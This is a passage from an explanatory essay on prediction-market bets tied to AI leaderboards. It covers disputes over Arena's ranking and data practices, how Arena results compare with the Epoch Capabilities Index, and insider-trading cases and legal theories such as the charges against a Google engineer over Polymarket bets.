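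Arena and the paper report similar figures for open models' share of the data. Arena says the paper puts this share at only 8.8%, when the true figure is 40.9%. But the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It lists another 29.7% separately for models whose weights anyone can download, which brings the total to 38.6%.

The data matters because a company can use it to train models for the kind of question Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena correctly replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would do equally well with human voters. However, the paper reports a 98.6% correlation between the test and Arena's ranking.

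"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish every test result and limit each company to, for example, three private models at a time. Arena agreed to neither, but promised to state that any company may test several versions and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's current "preliminary" label, which Polymarket disregards, appears to be a later version of the "provisional" label.

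Arena now also earns its money from companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, from selling detailed performance analysis to AI labs and other businesses. This gives Arena a reason to keep large labs happy, but also to protect the ranking's reputation, since the paid analysis draws on the same community of voters. There is no evidence that any company has bought a higher rank.

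### Does first place mean the best model?

In November 2026, Google was first on Arena's text leaderboard, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the index, reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points, five more than the previous best. On 17 November, it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

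New models sometimes need time to collect votes, which may explain part of the difference. But on 24 November traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning that month's market, so they did not expect either rival to catch up within a week. Anyone who read that price as a 97% chance that Google had the most capable model would have been misled.

Human voting has advantages over benchmarks. A benchmark's fixed questions can leak into a model's training data, and many benchmarks test only answers that a computer can mark. Arena's users bring their own questions, and they can judge whether an explanation is clear or an email sounds right. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Sean Goedecke recalls first thinking that human voting was the best possible way to find the strongest model, but he changed his mind after the ranking drifted away from people's general opinion of the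 models, including Anthropic's widely admired Claude Sonnet line.

The usual complaint is that voters reward answers that look good. Surge AI, which sells training data and has its own interest in the matter, argues that Arena's users skim two answers for a couple of seconds and pick the one they like without checking the facts. That is surely unfair to many of them, but even a careful voter may be unable to spot a mistake in a difficult proof or a long piece of code, and style control cannot correct for mistakes that voters miss. This problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer people can tell which of two expert-level answers is right.

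The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) thinks complex tests such as Arena are a better guide than multiple-choice exams to how useful a model is in practice, but are probably also easier to game. Arena's ranking may well be a better guide than the Epoch index for everyday writing and conversation. The index is probably more useful for difficult technical work, and a bet on Arena's text leaderboard is a poor substitute for it.

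## Case reports and court filings: insider trading

Some people learn a model's launch date or likely Arena score before the public does, and could use that information to profit on Polymarket. Such a bet is insider trading if they have a duty to the information's owner to keep it secret. No public case seems to involve the best-model markets. Most of the suspicious AI bets reported in the press were on when a company would release a model, and the criminal case against a Google engineer is about search rankings.

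### Who could know early

Staff at an AI lab may know a launch date weeks ahead. If the lab has tested the model privately on Arena, some of them also know roughly what it will score. Suppose a rival leads with 1,530 points, and an employee knows that the lab's model scored 1,545 in private tests and will launch on the 28th. The employee has good reason to bet on the lab. But the private score may have been high by chance, the launch may slip into the next month, or the rival may release something better on the 29th.

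A bet on a release date carries less of this risk because the payout depends only on the date, which is probably why most of the suspicion has been about release markets.

Arena's staff are better placed to trade on inside information than anyone at a single lab. They can see votes on unreleased models from several companies, and new votes before the public table includes them. They may also know when a model will enter the table. I have seen no suggestion that any of them has bet, but nobody outside Arena could easily tell if they had.

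Outsiders can learn a lot about upcoming models without breaching any duty. Anyone can use Arena until a model with an unfamiliar code name turns up, then guess from its writing style which company made it. People also search companies' apps and web pages for the names of unreleased models. Leaks are harder to classify, because someone who reads a leaked date on a public forum is in a different position from an employee's friend who gets it in a private message.

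Anthropic's win in February 2026 shows how valuable inside knowledge could be. Traders had given the company little chance in December, so anyone who knew in January how good Claude Opus 4.6 was could probably have bought very cheaply. The low December price suggests nobody at Anthropic was betting heavily by then, though that may only be because nobody there knew yet how good the model was.

### Bets on release dates

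In August 2025 some accounts bet on the launch of GPT-5. These bets were separate from the market on Arena's ranking, in which OpenAI's price rose and fell that month. Many people already expected the launch, so the bets alone are weak evidence of insider trading.

In early December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information. The Information later reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week that month.

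An account called AlphaRaccoon reportedly made much more, over $150,000, by betting on when Google would release Gemini 3, which came out in mid-November 2025. The account later became the subject of a criminal case.

### The charges against Michele Spagnuolo

On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that Spagnuolo was AlphaRaccoon. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, filed a civil suit the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's note, calls this the first prediction-market insider trading charge against an employee of a public company.

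The charged bets were on Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of the people and topics whose searches rose most. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), another law firm's note, reviews both complaints and describes no trade on an AI model. The press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, refers more broadly to "Google-related trades", which could include Gemini. But the CFTC's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026), is also about the search list, and Fortune (2026) describes the bets as being on search trends. The reported Gemini profit therefore appears to be outside the case. Prosecutors may have thought the trades behind it were innocent, too hard to prove illegal, or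 unnecessary to charge.

According to Sidley, Spagnuolo opened the account in May 2024, and Polymarket began taking bets on the search list around October 2025. Between 15 October and 4 December, Spagnuolo allegedly looked up the confidential results at least twice and traded soon afterwards. The first bets were on Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person. When Google's internal data changed, Spagnuolo allegedly switched to the singer d4vd, whom other traders gave almost no chance. The Next Web (2026) reports that the account also bet nearly $1 million against Bianca Censori finishing first and more than $600,000 against Pope Leo XIV.

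Google published the list on 4 December, with d4vd on top. Prosecutors say the account had risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. If almost every bet won, as they allege, the average price was about 70 cents a share (2.75 divided by 3.95), so much of the money went on outcomes that other traders already thought likely.

People on X and Discord soon guessed that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google. The account then lost its username, and prosecutors say Spagnuolo tried to hide the money with a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026).

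The FBI arrested Spagnuolo in New York. He entered no plea at his first hearing and was released on a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that in July 2026 his lawyers told a judge about several defenses they were considering. By then he was a former Google employee, and the allegations were still untested in court. The commodities charge carries up to 10 years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to 20 years each.

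### What prosecutors have to prove

Both fraud charges require a betrayal of Google, and knowing more than the people on the other side of the bet is not enough. But the two charges have different weak points.

Wire fraud requires that the defendant took "property", and confidential information does not always count. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. He had bought items shortly before OpenSea featured them on its homepage. According to Sidley, the ruling means that business information is property only if it has economic value of its own, much as a trade secret does. Prosecutors have therefore stressed how much Google spends on Year in Search and how much of the list's value depends on surprise.

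Google's statement may not help prosecutors, because a spokesperson told reporters that Spagnuolo had used "a tool available to all employees" to open marketing material. The defense could ask how valuable a secret was if the whole company could look it up. Prosecutors can answer that the tool carried a banner with the words "Google Confidential" in red and that Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality rules.

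Commodities fraud requires a certain kind of commodity contract, such as a "swap", but it does not require property. Carlton Fields, a law firm, explains that a swap can be any contract whose payment depends on an event with a commercial consequence. The CFTC says the event here is the search list and the consequence is its effect on Google's profits. Sidley doubts this argument will be easy to sustain, because the list seems to affect hardly anyone but Google.

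The case of Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier, may help to settle the point. Prosecutors accuse him of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reports that he had helped to plan the operation. Sidley thinks the swap argument is stronger in this case, since Maduro's fall could move the price of oil. The judge has left the swap question for the trial, which was about to open in December 2026, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). Other courts are considering the same question, and the CFTC's power over these markets depends on the answer, as Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* points out.

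Spagnuolo could also argue that the American statute does not cover his alleged trades, and a court may have to decide whether it does. He is an Italian citizen who lived in Switzerland, and he allegedly traded on Polymarket's international platform, which the law firm Akin Gump distinguishes from the US-regulated one.

These arguments would probably work somewhat better for the prosecution in a case against an employee who bet on a best-model market. A launch date or an unreleased model's score is useful to competitors, so it looks more like a trade secret than a list of popular singers does. The law firm Katten includes product plans among the kinds of company data that the government's theory could reach. First place on Arena can also help a company sell its models, which is at least arguably a commercial consequence. Arena's own staff would owe their duty to Arena, which has a clear financial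 interest in its votes because it sells analysis based on them. This is all a guess until courts decide what a swap is.

Prosecutors have also looked beyond Google. In September 2026, a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on the accounting firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

### What the companies and platforms have done

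Google called the engineer's alleged conduct "a serious breach of our policies", placed him on leave and said that it was working with investigators.

A few months earlier, in early 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to its internal investigation, had used confidential company information on prediction markets. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI also reminded its staff that they may not use such information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". The Information also reported the dismissal. OpenAI did not name the employee or identify the trades, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them were on a best-model market. No public information links the case to the four GPT-5.2 accounts.

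Other technology companies have been extending their rules too. Many of the old policies were about trading shares, and an employee could have thought they did not cover a $500 bet on a launch date.

The platforms have been more ambivalent about insider trading. Gizmodo says that Polymarket and Kalshi have actively courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets are a useful signal. But in June 2026 a leading platform, which Sidley does not name, said it would make some users verify their employer before trading in markets with a higher risk of insider trading. This should deter careless employees, but it will do less to stop an employee from passing a release date to a friend.

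### Why a well-timed bet is not proof

People notice suspicious accounts after they win, but don't look for the accounts that bet just as confidently on the wrong week. Suppose 1,000 people with no inside information each put $100 on a randomly chosen launch date at 25 cents a share, and the winners stake everything on the next launch in the same way. After four launches, about four people will have won every time (1,000 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 3.9), and each will have $25,600 and a record that looks like insider trading.

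Skill can produce the same pattern as inside information. In August 2025, Foster McCoy made $10,000 within hours by noticing that other people were misreading a public leaderboard. The four GPT-5.2 accounts together made not much more. New accounts and large bets are grounds for suspicion, but someone without inside information might also open a new account out of caution or bet a lot out of confidence.

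Investigators say they can match Spagnuolo's trades with visits to Google's internal tool, and that the bets changed when the data did. Luck does not explain that pattern well. Nobody has published similar evidence about the GPT-5.2 bets. It would have to show who owned the accounts, what the owners could see at work and when they saw it. Polymarket's trades are public, but the other records belong to OpenAI.

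### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

The case for allowing insider trading is that a prediction market exists to produce accurate prices, and insiders have the best information. If an Anthropic employee had bought shares in January 2026 until the price rose from 5 cents to 50, everyone else would have had a better forecast for February. A defender might consider this argument correct as far as it goes and say that critics who deny it are arguing about the wrong thing.

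But the improvement is worth little here. The employee's information becomes public at launch, so trading on it gives only a few days or weeks of warning about which company will lead a leaderboard, perhaps by a handful of points. Few people outside the market would do anything differently. Forecasts for a year or more ahead would be more useful, but insiders know much less about those, because their rivals' models and often their own do not exist yet.

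Other traders pay for the warning that insiders' trades provide. Suppose someone sells Yes shares in a company that outsiders give an 18% chance. If every buyer is an outsider, the seller breaks even at 18 cents a share. If one buyer in ten is an insider who buys only when certain to win, the seller must charge 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 100, or about 26 cents, to avoid losing money on average. Outsiders pay the extra 8 cents, and some will stop trading, which also removes their information from the price. Professional traders can fairly be expected to know this risk when they bet on other companies' secrets, but that defense is weak when applied to someone who took Polymarket's price for an honest guess.

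The harm to employers is harder for defenders to answer, because it comes from the same price movement they want. If "OpenAI by December 13" jumps from 30 to 80 cents, competitors such as Google learn about the launch too, and can bring forward their own announcements or cut prices. If OpenAI wanted the public to know its launch date, it could publish the date itself for free.

The worst problem is that some insiders can change the result. A manager who has bet against their own company by buying No shares gains if a launch slips from the 30th to the 1st, and software launches slip so often that the delay wouldn't look suspicious. Someone at Arena might affect how soon a new model enters the table. In both cases the price could turn out to be accurate because the trader caused the outcome. Sports leagues forbid players to bet on their own games for this reason, and it applies equally to a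 lab's launch team. It applies less to a junior engineer who has only seen a date in a calendar, but that engineer still owes the employer a duty of secrecy, and outsiders can't tell the two bets apart.
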